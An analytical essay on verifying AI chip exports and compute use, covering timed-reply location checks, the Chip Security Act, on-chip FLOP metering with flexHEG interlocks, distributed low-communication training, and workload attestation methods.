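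Someone still has to visit the site to learn why a chip isn't responding or whether another computer is responding in its place. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes on-site inspections as effective but labor-intensive, and best reserved for high-risk exports. Video tours cost less, but an owner can stage them or fake the video feed with AI.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen studied these options for CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. CSET concluded that timed replies and physical inspections are the two best ways to verify a chip's location, and that timed replies are more cost-effective. It favors timed replies supplemented by a small number of inspections.

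An inspector can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. Suppose the company has shipped 500 of its 10,000 chips to China and left computers in Malaysia that answer location checks with those chips' keys. An inspector who asks to see 60 chips, picked at random by serial number from the full list, has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.95^60) of asking for at least one that is missing. This assumes the company cannot bring chips back or substitute convincing copies before the inspector arrives.

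### What Nvidia has offered

Nvidia's public position has shifted since 2025, but the company has committed to less than supporters of location checks want. In its campaign against mandatory controls, it said its chips should have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements that Congress was then considering "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

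Representative Foster gives a different account of what Nvidia said in private. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives told him "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions. Foster says they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. His account fits the engineering evidence, but he is a sponsor of the bill and nobody else has confirmed the conversation.

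In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software it presented as a way for customers to track the performance of their chips across data centers. The company confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. Infobae reported that when MIT Technology Review asked again in early October 2026, Nvidia avoided the question and sent a statement calling the known diversion of controlled products insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has.

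About two months later, the company said it would make the software compulsory for some cloud providers abroad. Eastland identifies them as "neoclouds", companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and reports that the software can track the chips for US government audits. This makes location reporting a condition of doing business with Nvidia for those customers. Smugglers are less likely to comply, and a tool designed to help owners watch their own chips has to meet a much higher standard if the owner may be cheating. The requirement also doesn't cover buyers who are not neoclouds.

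### The Chip Security Act

US export rules already contained a small precedent for location checks. According to *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the Bureau of Industry and Security made one type of export authorization, the National Validated End User program, depend on whether applicants could verify that chips had stayed in the intended country. The agency named delay-based checks as one possible method.

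The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make location verification a general requirement. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill covered high-performance chips in two export-control categories and would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the revised text gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with techniques available when the bill becomes law. The Commerce Department would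 choose which of the accepted methods to require.

Rehman says she has no legal experience, but she raises a serious objection to the bill's wording. It calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or unannounced. If the owner knows when the inspectors are coming, it can move evidence before they arrive, and the 95 percent chance in the earlier example is no longer reliable. The department could fix this in its regulations without waiting for Congress. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long and notes that they were shorter in the 2025 version.

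Supporters and opponents have argued over whether the bill would let Washington switch off chips abroad. *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, states that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause the group quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". It would not stop a chip maker from adding one voluntarily.

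The group also argues that location checks could allow more exports, because the government would no longer have to choose between broad restrictions and sales it cannot track. But Winter-Levy told Transformer that checks are useful only while the US government wants to restrict China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop wanting to. Washington has since moved toward tighter restrictions, partly because of an investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

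By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On the morning of December 3, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an advocate of AI regulation who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 percent. Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports that later that day Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the three bills, which had changed little. His approval probably improved the odds. Congress still had to pass the defense package, as it has every year for half a century.

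### Chips that stay put and users who do not

Location checks don't detect remote rental, even if every check works. If the company rented all 10,000 chips to an AI developer in Shenzhen, the chips would still be in Malaysia and would still respond to the checks correctly and on time.

Rental on this scale is common. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rental supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. If so, China would keep a large share of its supply even if location checks caught every smuggled chip. The checks might even increase rental, since a developer who can no longer obtain smuggled chips has more reason to rent.

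In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that caps the computing power that Chinese firms may rent and requires licenses for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. ChinaTalk points out that the rental cap doesn't apply inside the United States, so Chinese firms could move their business from data centers in Johor, in southern Malaysia, to data centers in northern Virginia. A location check would confirm that those chips were in the United States, where export rules allow them to be. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the two bills being considered alongside the Chip Security Act, also addresses remote access, but Eastland describes its provisions as covering overseas data centers.

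Cloud providers would have to do most of the enforcement of a rental cap. They would need to know who each customer is, including any parent company behind a local subsidiary, and how much computing power that customer uses. Timed replies from the chips don't provide either piece of information.

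## Usage metering: how much computation a chip or cluster has done

Limits on how much computing power a customer may rent, or how much may go into one model, work only if somebody measures the amount. So far regulators have relied on developers' own figures, whereas usage metering would take the figures from the chips. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Ansari points out that neither included an independent technical way to check the reported numbers.

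### Counters on one chip

Nvidia's H100 already has the debugging counters that RAND suggested capping through licenses. Ansari reports that their readings include power consumption and traffic over both NVLink, which connects GPUs to each other, and PCIe, which connects them to the rest of the server. An owner who gets control of the firmware could reset a count or replace it before the chip signs it.

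Several readings together are harder to fake than one. If a chip reported almost no operations while drawing close to its maximum power, an inspector would have good reason to investigate. Petrie and Aarne expect that even an adversary who can falsify individual readings may struggle to keep them all consistent. An early memo on flexHEG, published on Yoshua Bengio's website (2024), lists performance counters and a tamper-protected clock among the inputs to the on-chip checker. With a clock, a verifier could tell whether a count covers the whole month or omits a week in which the owner may have run the chip with the counter disabled.

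The regulator also has to decide what to count. Clock cycles give only an upper limit on computation. An H100 that performs at most 10^15 FLOP a second at 1.7 billion cycles a second can do at most about 590,000 FLOP per cycle. The license for 10^15 cycles in Petrie's firmware design therefore allows up to 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP, but a chip running at 40 percent of its peak would do only about 2.4 × 10^20.

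Counting operations directly is closer to what the laws describe, but the result depends on the number format. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* lists 16 H100s at about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit numbers. If a rule specifies only "FLOP" and not the format, a developer who switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could reach the threshold in half the time without getting a model twice as good.

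The usage allowance in a license sets a limit on the count. Suppose the regulator wants to limit the company's cluster of 10,000 chips to 10^25 FLOP. It could grant each chip an allowance worth 10^21 FLOP and then stop issuing licenses. The chips would not need to share their counts, because the 10,000 allowances add up to 10^25 FLOP. In the design from *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, however, each security block counts only the operation it controls, so the regulator would first have to work out how many of those operations correspond to 10^21 FLOP on the whole chip.

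An owner could also save up allowances by leaving chips idle. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports, which would show the regulator how much unused allowance each chip has.

Ansari rates on-chip metering as "requires R&D" and compares the existing counters with two designs that would be harder to tamper with. Small security blocks offer redundancy but are exposed across the surface of the chip. A single guarantee processor in a protected enclosure is easier to harden, but an attacker who defeats it defeats the whole meter. Ansari suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and enclosed processors for international agreements. That seems sensible, but enclosed processors are a long way off. Ansari cites an estimate that it would take another four years after chip firms finish developing such hardware for enough of the new chips to be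 in use.

### Why a cluster is harder to count

The 10^25 FLOP limit in the example covers everything the cluster does, so it would shut down a legitimate chatbot as well as a secret training run. Most compute rules concern the amount of computation used for one model, which no single counter records. Thousands of chips share the training, and some may do other work in the same month, so any one counter is far too low and the sum of all the counters may be far too high.

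If usage metering relies on owners to report which chips did what, they could misreport it. Petrie and Aarne describe how a developer with its own data center could claim that 80 percent of its computing power serves users and 20 percent trains models, when the entire facility is working on one training run. If the developer had 10,000 chips, it would report 10^25 FLOP of training after about 145 days, when the true figure was 5 × 10^25. A cloud provider might notice that all the chips were communicating with each other, but a company that owns its data center has no such provider. The company could also split a training run over time and declare the parts as unrelated runs, even though each one continues from the results of the last.

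Petrie and Aarne's solution is to attach the count to the data. In their flexHEG design, everything entering or leaving the chip must pass through a component called the interlock. The interlock logs the computation that could have contributed to the data on its chip, including computation done elsewhere. The procedure has four steps.

1. The operator turns each chip off, long enough to clear its memory, and then on again. No results from earlier work remain on the chip.
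2. The interlock gives itself a new session identity and sets the FLOP count for that session to zero. The count then rises as the chip works.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock puts its entire log in front of the data.
4. The receiving interlock reads the log and adds any sources it has not seen before. If it already has a source, it keeps whichever count is higher.

Keeping a separate entry for each source prevents double counting. In the paper's example, chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 FLOP and sends its own result back, so the true total is 3,000 FLOP. The table compares the logs with a simpler method, in which each chip keeps one running total and adds whatever total arrives with the data.

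| Event | A's log | B's log | Single running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | Empty | A has 2,000 |
| A sends data to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 | B has 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 FLOP | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | B has 3,000 |
| B sends data to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A adds 3,000 to its own 2,000 and has 5,000 |

The running total counts A's work twice because the number 3,000 doesn't show that 2,000 of it came from A. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so the error grows quickly. If the two chips kept passing data back and forth without doing any more work, the running total would exceed 28 million after 20 messages, while the per-source log would stay at 3,000. If A then did another 500 FLOP and sent more data, B would replace A's old entry of 2,000 with 2,500 and get the correct total of 3,500.

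The logs are fairly small. Each entry needs 16 bytes for the session identity and 12 bytes for the count, enough to count to about 8 × 10^28. A log for the company's 10,000 chips would take up around 280 kilobytes. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 30 megabytes for a million sources, which they consider insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips usually exchange. The log would add proportionally more data to short, frequent messages, and they suggest that intermediate nodes could summarize the counts for whole groups of chips.

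A chip may still be computing while it sends its output, so a log sent first could leave out later work that affected the rest of the output. The interlock therefore adds a margin to the logged count in advance. For a chip doing 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second and a transfer lasting a tenth of a second, the margin would be 4 × 10^13 FLOP. If the chip exceeds the margin, the interlock stops the transfer. It also holds back incoming data until the transfer ends, so that new data can't influence output whose log has already been sent. The margin doesn't build up over many transfers, because the receiving chip keeps the highest count instead of adding the counts together.

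When a finished model leaves the cluster, the interlock can issue a signed certificate with the full log. This would give the regulator an upper bound on the computation behind that model, whatever the company says about how it used the chips. The bound could be much too high even if the owner is honest. If chips serving a chatbot pass customer conversations to chips training a new model, the log adds the chatbot's computation to the new model's total. To avoid this, owners would have to keep unrelated jobs apart and restart chips between them.

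The log can also undercount computation, because it records only work that led to a message. Suppose 100 chips try to produce a worked solution to a math problem for use in training, and only the chip that succeeds sends anything. The model's log would omit the work of the other 99. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge this exception in a footnote, but it could matter a good deal if developers discard most of what their models produce when generating training data.

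Cryptography has to protect the logs in transit, or an owner could alter them between chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate very roughly that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of its computing power, and they suggest using dedicated hardware for it. Ansari writes that the literature has not addressed how much overhead would come from passing all of a chip's data through a guarantee processor. The 3 percent estimate is a partial answer, since it covers encryption but not the delays from inspecting and holding data.

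### Earlier results disguised as outside data

Restarting the chips clears their memory, but the owner may have saved the results elsewhere. A company could train a model up to the limit, copy its weights to an ordinary disk, restart the cluster, and reload the weights as "training data". The new log would start from zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP "laundering".

They propose two remedies. In the first, the interlock computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of any data entering the cluster and logs it with the amount of data. An auditor inspects the data, perhaps by checking the sources of a random sample, and signs a statement that people produced it. If the auditor's hash matches the one in the log, the data did not come from an undeclared run. Model-generated data would fail this test, but the owner could presumably bring it in with the certificate from the chips that generated it,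 so that the computation used to generate it counts toward the new total.

The other remedy lets the owner bring back an earlier model's weights but makes them wait before continuing the training. An auditor confirms only that the hash existed some months earlier, without looking at the data. A public blockchain containing the hash could provide the same evidence.

Petrie and Aarne calculate how much this would slow an owner down if chips halt when a workload reaches 10^26 FLOP and results must wait three months before they can re-enter. Reaching 10^27 FLOP would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. They give ten restarts and at least 30 months, but the first run needs no restart.

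Training time adds to these delays. A cluster of 100,000 chips, ten times the size of the company's, could complete each run in about 29 days, so the delays would stretch nine and a half months of training to about three years. The owner could use the chips to advance three other models during each three-month wait, so the rule slows progress on any one model much more than it reduces the cluster's output.

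Both remedies are awkward for a chatbot, which takes in new data all day and has to answer within seconds. Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts enter without an explanation or a delay as long as the interlock records the running total. But if users send 10 million messages a day averaging 2 kilobytes each, the cluster takes in 20 gigabytes daily and 140 gigabytes in a week, as much as the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters stored as 16-bit numbers. A limit low enough to keep out such a model could therefore stop a busy chatbot within a week, unless the regulator found a way to apply it separately to each group of chips.

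### What the total leaves open

A meter that reports only total computation can't distinguish training a model from running a busy chatbot. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second each, the company's 10,000 chips perform 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days in either case.

The per-source logs can partly distinguish running a chatbot from training a model on the whole cluster. Suppose the cluster runs many separate copies of the chatbot, each on eight chips. The log for any one answer would list eight sources and at most 8 × 10^21 FLOP for the month, whereas the log for a model trained on the whole cluster would list 10,000 sources and 10^25 FLOP. The regulator could conclude that no chatbot output relied on more than a tiny fraction of the cluster's total computation.

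This still shows only how the chips were connected, not what they computed. A climate simulation on all 10,000 chips would produce the same kind of log as a training run. A chatbot whose copies share stored results could also have thousands of sources in each log, even with no training.

### Limits on linking chips

A regulator could also restrict how many chips can work together, which limits the computation available to one model without counting it. RAND proposed a "fixed set", in which each chip communicates at high speed only with preauthorized chips in its group, or pod, and much more slowly with any others. A pod of 256 chips at the speed assumed above would need about three years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

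Ansari traces one version of this idea to a request for comment from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which suggested limiting communication outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The H100's NVLink already provides fast communication inside a pod, but no chip enforces the limit outside it. Ansari rates limits built into chips as "speculative" and limits on the networks around them as "near-term". Nobody has published an analysis of what speed limit would prevent the largest training runs without affecting legitimate scientific computing.

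American export policy has approached the same problem by counting chips. Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported in March that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule requiring US approval for AI chip shipments to anywhere in the world. According to a Fudan University analysis, the leaked terms depended on how much computing power a buyer wanted, with a bottom tier for fewer than 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs or their equivalent. Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* adds that foreign operators of very large clusters would have had to invest in American AI infrastructure.

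The draft never took effect. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that the government withdrew it on March 13 and that an official described the discussions as preliminary.

The rule that did take effect, on November 19, is the cap on renting to Chinese firms described in the section on location, and it applies more directly to linked chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers need a license if they know a data center will provide companies from China and other restricted countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 gets nearly the same score for 8-bit and 16-bit work, so TPP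 avoids the problem with number formats. The threshold is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Total processing performance (TPP) measures what chips could do at full speed, so a limit based on it doesn't require metering actual use. The rule relies on data centers knowing their customers, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data center refuses to provide information about its customers. But a capacity limit doesn't restrict how long a customer can use the chips. With 750 H100s, a customer could repeat DeepSeek's V3 run in about five months and reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year.

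The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It is hard to tell from this wording whether that includes small sites that train separately and occasionally exchange compressed updates.

### Training across many small sites

Training usually requires chips to exchange updates after every step, over connections of 400 gigabits per second or more. A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) needs far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps on different data. The sites then compress their changes, average them, and continue training from the result.

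*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* uses a simulator to estimate how large a training run an evader could complete by splitting it across small sites. Each site is limited to the equivalent of 16 H100s, because a proposed international agreement would require larger sites to be registered. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, and the evader has about two years. The simulator looks for the cheapest hardware that would reach each training threshold.

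| Training threshold | Sites | Hardware cost | Centralized training that would give equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column is lower than the threshold in the two larger cases because small sites don't have enough memory for a model of the best size, so they train a smaller one for much longer than is efficient. The $3.8 billion operation would produce a model about as good as one trained centrally with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the paper's figure for GPT-4, a model from 2023. The paper's figures therefore don't support its conclusion that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models".

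The estimates are least certain for the largest runs. The simulator's main efficiency figures come from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the lowest threshold in the table. The case that such runs could cross 10^24 FLOP is therefore quite strong, but estimates for 10^26 FLOP extrapolate far beyond the published results.

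The findings weaken the case for limits on linking chips. A limit of 1 gigabyte per second would allow connections 80 times faster than those in the simulation. According to the paper, RAND's fixed set would directly block the communication DiLoCo depends on, but that would be true only if the permitted speed were far lower than the one the Bureau suggested. In the simulation, 10^25 FLOP can still be reached for $119 million at 30 megabits per second. The cost becomes prohibitive for most evaders only at around 10 megabits per second, where it rises to $2.8 billion.

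Registration rules could work better if they took memory into account. Fifty older A100 chips have about the same computing power as 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, so they can hold a larger model without crossing a threshold based on computing power. The paper proposes also requiring registration above 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, and estimates that this would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 FLOP model by roughly 50 percent. The evader would also need about five times as many sites for the same quality, with more staff who might report the operation. Monitoring internet traffic is less promising because a site can operate on less than 40 megabits per second, below the average upload speed of an American home.

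Splitting a run across sites is much less effective against metering inside the chips, since moving chips apart doesn't change their counts. The inefficiency of a split run also makes it easier to catch. In the 10^25 FLOP case, computation is only 37 percent as useful as it would be in a single cluster, so the chips would have to perform about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. If every chip had a flexHEG interlock, updates sent between sites would carry their logs with them, as they do inside a data center.

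An evader would more likely use some chips without meters. The paper notes that distributed runs can combine different types of chips, including older, unregistered ones. Updates from those chips would reach the metered ones as outside data. Petrie and Aarne thought that a delay of even a few seconds might be enough to discourage this, but that looks optimistic for DiLoCo. One compressed update for a model of 160 billion parameters would be about 2 gigabytes, assuming 16-bit numbers and the simulator's compression of 150 times. At 100 megabits per second, it would take nearly three minutes to arrive even without an added delay. A limit on the total amount of unexplained data would work better than a short delay, because every update adds another 2 gigabytes.

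### Capability that a training threshold misses

Even an exact count of training computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* cites an estimate that the efficiency of training methods triples each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 10^25 in two years. Ansari reports that the computation used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, and that some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. A higher threshold would exempt models that are no longer near the frontier, but also more efficient models with the capabilities that originally worried regulators.

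Developers can also add capability without crossing the threshold. Ansari summarizes four ways to do this, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified.

Fine-tuning gives an existing model a relatively small amount of further training. A company could download Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and released publicly, and fine-tune it with 10^23 FLOP. If the regulator counted only the company's own computation, the model would fall far below the EU's threshold. A flexHEG interlock would record the downloaded weights as outside data, and the regulator could then add Meta's published figure to the total.

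In model expansion, a developer trains a model below the threshold, then adds parameters and continues training. Per-source logs should reveal this if the work stays on metered chips, because the smaller model's log carries over to the expanded model.

Reusing one model to train another is harder to detect. In distillation, for example, a new model learns from the outputs of a larger one and gains some of the larger model's ability without repeating its training. If those outputs are ordinary text from a model on unmetered chips, an auditor would have to recognize that no person wrote them, which a hash can't show.

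The remaining route is to spend more computation when the model is in use. A model can often give better answers if it works longer on each question, so developers can replace some training computation with computation during use. Suppose the company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and then lets it use ten times as much computation on each question. The training count stays the same. The meters on the chips record the extra computation, but their total would rise in the same way if the chatbot had ten times as many users.

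## Attested and monitored workloads: evidence of what ran, without a formal proof

A meter counts computation but doesn't show what it was for, so the regulator also needs evidence about the workload itself. FlexHEG could collect this evidence, in addition to using its interlock to attach FLOP counts to data.

### The flexHEG design

FlexHEG has two main parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small computer that gathers data about the AI chip's work, applies the rules and signs the results. It is much simpler than the AI chip, so its designers could publish the whole design for outsiders to audit. Petrie and Aarne also suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accepting the majority result, so that a backdoor in one could not decide the outcome. The secure enclosure protects the processor, its keys and its measurements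 from the owner. For more robust checks, Petrie and Aarne propose adding an interlock, which lets the guarantee processor observe the chip's traffic directly instead of relying on data the chip reports.

An interlock closer to the chip's core can monitor more data but has to work faster. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its own memory, 900 gigabytes with neighboring GPUs and 128 gigabytes with the rest of the server. Petrie and Aarne favor putting the interlock in the network card that connects a server to the wider data center, because another company could build it without redesigning the AI chip. The card could also read the chip's memory, but NVLink traffic between neighboring GPUs would not pass through it, so the enclosure might have to surround the whole group.

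The interlocks also control which chips can work together. Before a job starts, the owner lists the chips that will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send data to and uses them to share a new key for decrypting its traffic, so chips outside the list cannot read the data. In one version, an outside authority must approve the list first. A regulator would then know that 2,000 of the company's 10,000 chips were about to work as one cluster, but not what they would compute.

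"Flexible" refers to the rules, which the parties can change after the chips are in use. Training methods change faster than data centers replace hardware, so a fixed rule could soon miss the workloads it was meant to catch. To install an update, the guarantee processor computes the new firmware's hash, checks each signature against a list of authorized signers, and counts each signer once. It accepts the update if at least k of the n signers have signed it. If three of five governments had to sign, no single government could tighten or abolish the controls. Small changes could require fewer signatures than large ones, and an update could change the list of signers.

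An owner might refuse to install a stricter rule. This matters little for verification, because the chip's signed statement identifies the version it used. For enforcement, Petrie and Aarne propose licenses that specify a minimum version, so an owner with a three-month license could put off an update for up to three months. Buyers may also want a guarantee that some basic level of use can never be revoked. But if the permanent rules behind that guarantee contained a security flaw, nobody could fix it without the owners' cooperation.

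Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to check a workload with this hardware.

| Method | What the checker receives | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Logs and snapshots | Copies of memory from random moments, with the owner's code and data | Which model the chips ran, or how the owner trained it |
| Automatic classification | Power use, network traffic and memory patterns, sometimes with code | The likely type of workload |
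| Declared compute graph | The owner's list of operations, and samples of the results | Whether the list is accurate and meets the rule |
| Restricted framework | Requests made through a limited set of functions | That the workload used only those functions |

### Snapshots for auditors

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a four-step snapshot method to let governments check large training runs after the fact.

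1. At random moments, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It records a hash of the copy where the owner cannot alter it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of the training, which contains the data in order, the settings, and copies of the whole model saved at intervals.
3. An inspector examines a random selection of chips and asks the owner for the weights and transcript that match the recorded hashes.
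4. A computer cluster that both sides trust repeats a few short segments of the training and checks that each leads from one saved copy to approximately the next.

The timing has to be random, or the owner could load false weights just before each snapshot.

The inspector needs to examine only a few chips. Suppose the company secretly trains a model on 2,000 of its 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average. Each chip in the secret run has a 95 percent chance (1 − e^−3) of taking at least one snapshot. A chip picked at random from the whole cluster therefore has a 19 percent chance of containing evidence, and examining 11 chips gives a 90 percent chance of finding some. Shavit estimated that catching a 10^25 FLOP run among 10 million chips worldwide within a month would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips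 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

These numbers hold only if the inspector can tell a true transcript from a forged one, which is an unsolved problem. Hardware noise makes repeated training runs diverge, so the inspector must accept an approximate match, and researchers have forged transcripts that passed an earlier test of this kind. A dishonest company would also have the real transcript to work from, and might spend more on the forgery than on the original training.

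Shavit suggests that owners record a hash of their data and settings before training begins, when they cannot yet know which weights the snapshots will capture. This is hard to apply to reinforcement learning, now a common part of training, because the model can generate its own data as it trains.

Shavit found no simple way for firmware to distinguish training from other heavy computation such as climate modeling, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt. Inference is easier to check, because snapshots from chips that only run a chatbot should all match parts of the same finished model.

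The weights and transcripts are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Under Shavit's plan, the inspector receives only hashes at first. The owner later loads the real data into the trusted cluster, which has no outside connection and reports only whether the checks succeeded. Petrie and Aarne suggest simpler compromises, such as keeping the logs sealed unless there is an incident, or releasing them after a delay, when the secrets are less valuable.

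### Automatic classification

A classifier would estimate the type of workload from power use, network traffic, memory patterns and perhaps the chip's code. It could run on the guarantee processor and report only its conclusion, so the company's model and data would stay private. The owner would not have to change its software.

Even a fairly accurate classifier could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 1,000 jobs a month and one of them breaks the rules. If the classifier catches 95 percent of forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1 percent of permitted ones, it will raise about ten false alarms for each real one. The company may not want to reveal a flagged job to show that it followed the rules. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it could instead demonstrate a simple, harmless job that triggers the same alarm.

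An owner with a copy of the classifier could keep modifying a forbidden job until it passed, and might accept the loss of efficiency this would probably cause. Keeping the classifier secret would help, though states might steal it and some treaties would require sharing it with everyone. Regulators could also run improved classifiers on old logs, so a covert owner would worry that a disguise that works today might fail next year. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model on the owner's premises could do some of this analysis.

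### A declared compute graph

The guarantee processor could require the owner's software to declare its workload as a compute graph, a description of the operations and the data that passes between them, so that the processor doesn't have to infer the workload's type. With a static declaration, the owner supplies the whole graph in advance, and the processor can reject it before any work begins. This doesn't suit programs whose steps depend on their data, such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text through only some parts of the network. A dynamic declaration can handle these models because it describes each operation as it happens, but a violation may already be under way when the processor detects it.

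The guarantee processor would analyze the graph for features relevant to the rule, such as updates to a model's weights. It could then sign a certificate of compliance without disclosing the graph. This would give the regulator firmer evidence than a classifier would and reveal less than an audit, as long as the declaration was true.

To test the declaration, the processor could repeat some of the work. Petrie and Aarne want it to be powerful enough to match one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, which would let it recompute about 1/192 of the chip's operations. If it recomputes a random fraction p of the operations and k of the declared results are false, its chance of catching at least one is

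1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1/192, the chance rises quickly with the number of false results.

| False results | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 percent |
| 100 | 41 percent |
| 1,000 | 99.5 percent |

Disguising a large training run as a chatbot would require far more than 1,000 false results, so the processor would almost certainly detect it. An owner who needed only ten false results, perhaps to hide a small edit to a model, would usually go undetected. Petrie and Aarne propose recomputing a portion of every result, which would immediately expose any result that was wrong throughout. The formula would then apply to individual false numbers.

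The calculation assumes that the owner can neither predict which operations the processor will check nor give it false inputs and outputs. It also covers only the operations declared in the graph. To detect extra work by the chip, the processor would need other evidence, such as unexplained power use or changes in memory.

The graph could also become very large. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each chip runs ten kernels (small programs that carry out operations) a second and that describing each kernel takes 1 kilobyte. That makes 10 kilobytes a second per chip, or 1 gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips working together. No single guarantee processor could store the whole graph for long, so the processors would have to divide the analysis and share summaries.

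Ten kernels a second looks far too low for a chatbot. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a synthetic test that imitated text generation and ran about 181 kernels per step, with each step taking about 2.5 milliseconds. That is about 72,000 kernels a second, or 72 megabytes of descriptions per chip. The steps are repetitive, so the log could describe the sequence once and then record only the differences. How much space this would save is unknown, and the 10-kilobyte figure is too uncertain to base a design on.

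### A restricted programming framework

The last method limits what the owner can make the chip do. Developers already write most AI programs with frameworks such as PyTorch, which provide ready-made functions for building and running models. A regulator could require a special framework and block any other access to the chip. For example, if the framework required users to declare a model's size before starting a job, it could easily enforce a size limit, and the regulator might need to see only the declared size.

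For the company's cluster, the regulator might want a framework that can run models but not train them. Training consists largely of the same matrix multiplications as inference, so a developer could rebuild the training functions even if the framework left them out. The framework would also have to prevent programs from changing the weights after loading them, or from storing and using an altered copy.

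This method makes fewer errors than a classifier, but strict limits can block legitimate work. For example, a framework that allowed only static declarations would exclude many mixture-of-experts models. Bugs are another risk. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting PyTorch to save time, but warn that its code was not originally intended to be secure.

### Trusted execution environments

FlexHEG is still a proposal with early prototypes, but data centers can already buy hardware that provides some of the same evidence. This hardware creates a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer. It encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the operator never has, detects tampering with that memory, and attests to the software loaded at launch. Cloud customers use TEEs to protect their data from the operator, and a regulator would use them to check what the operator ran.

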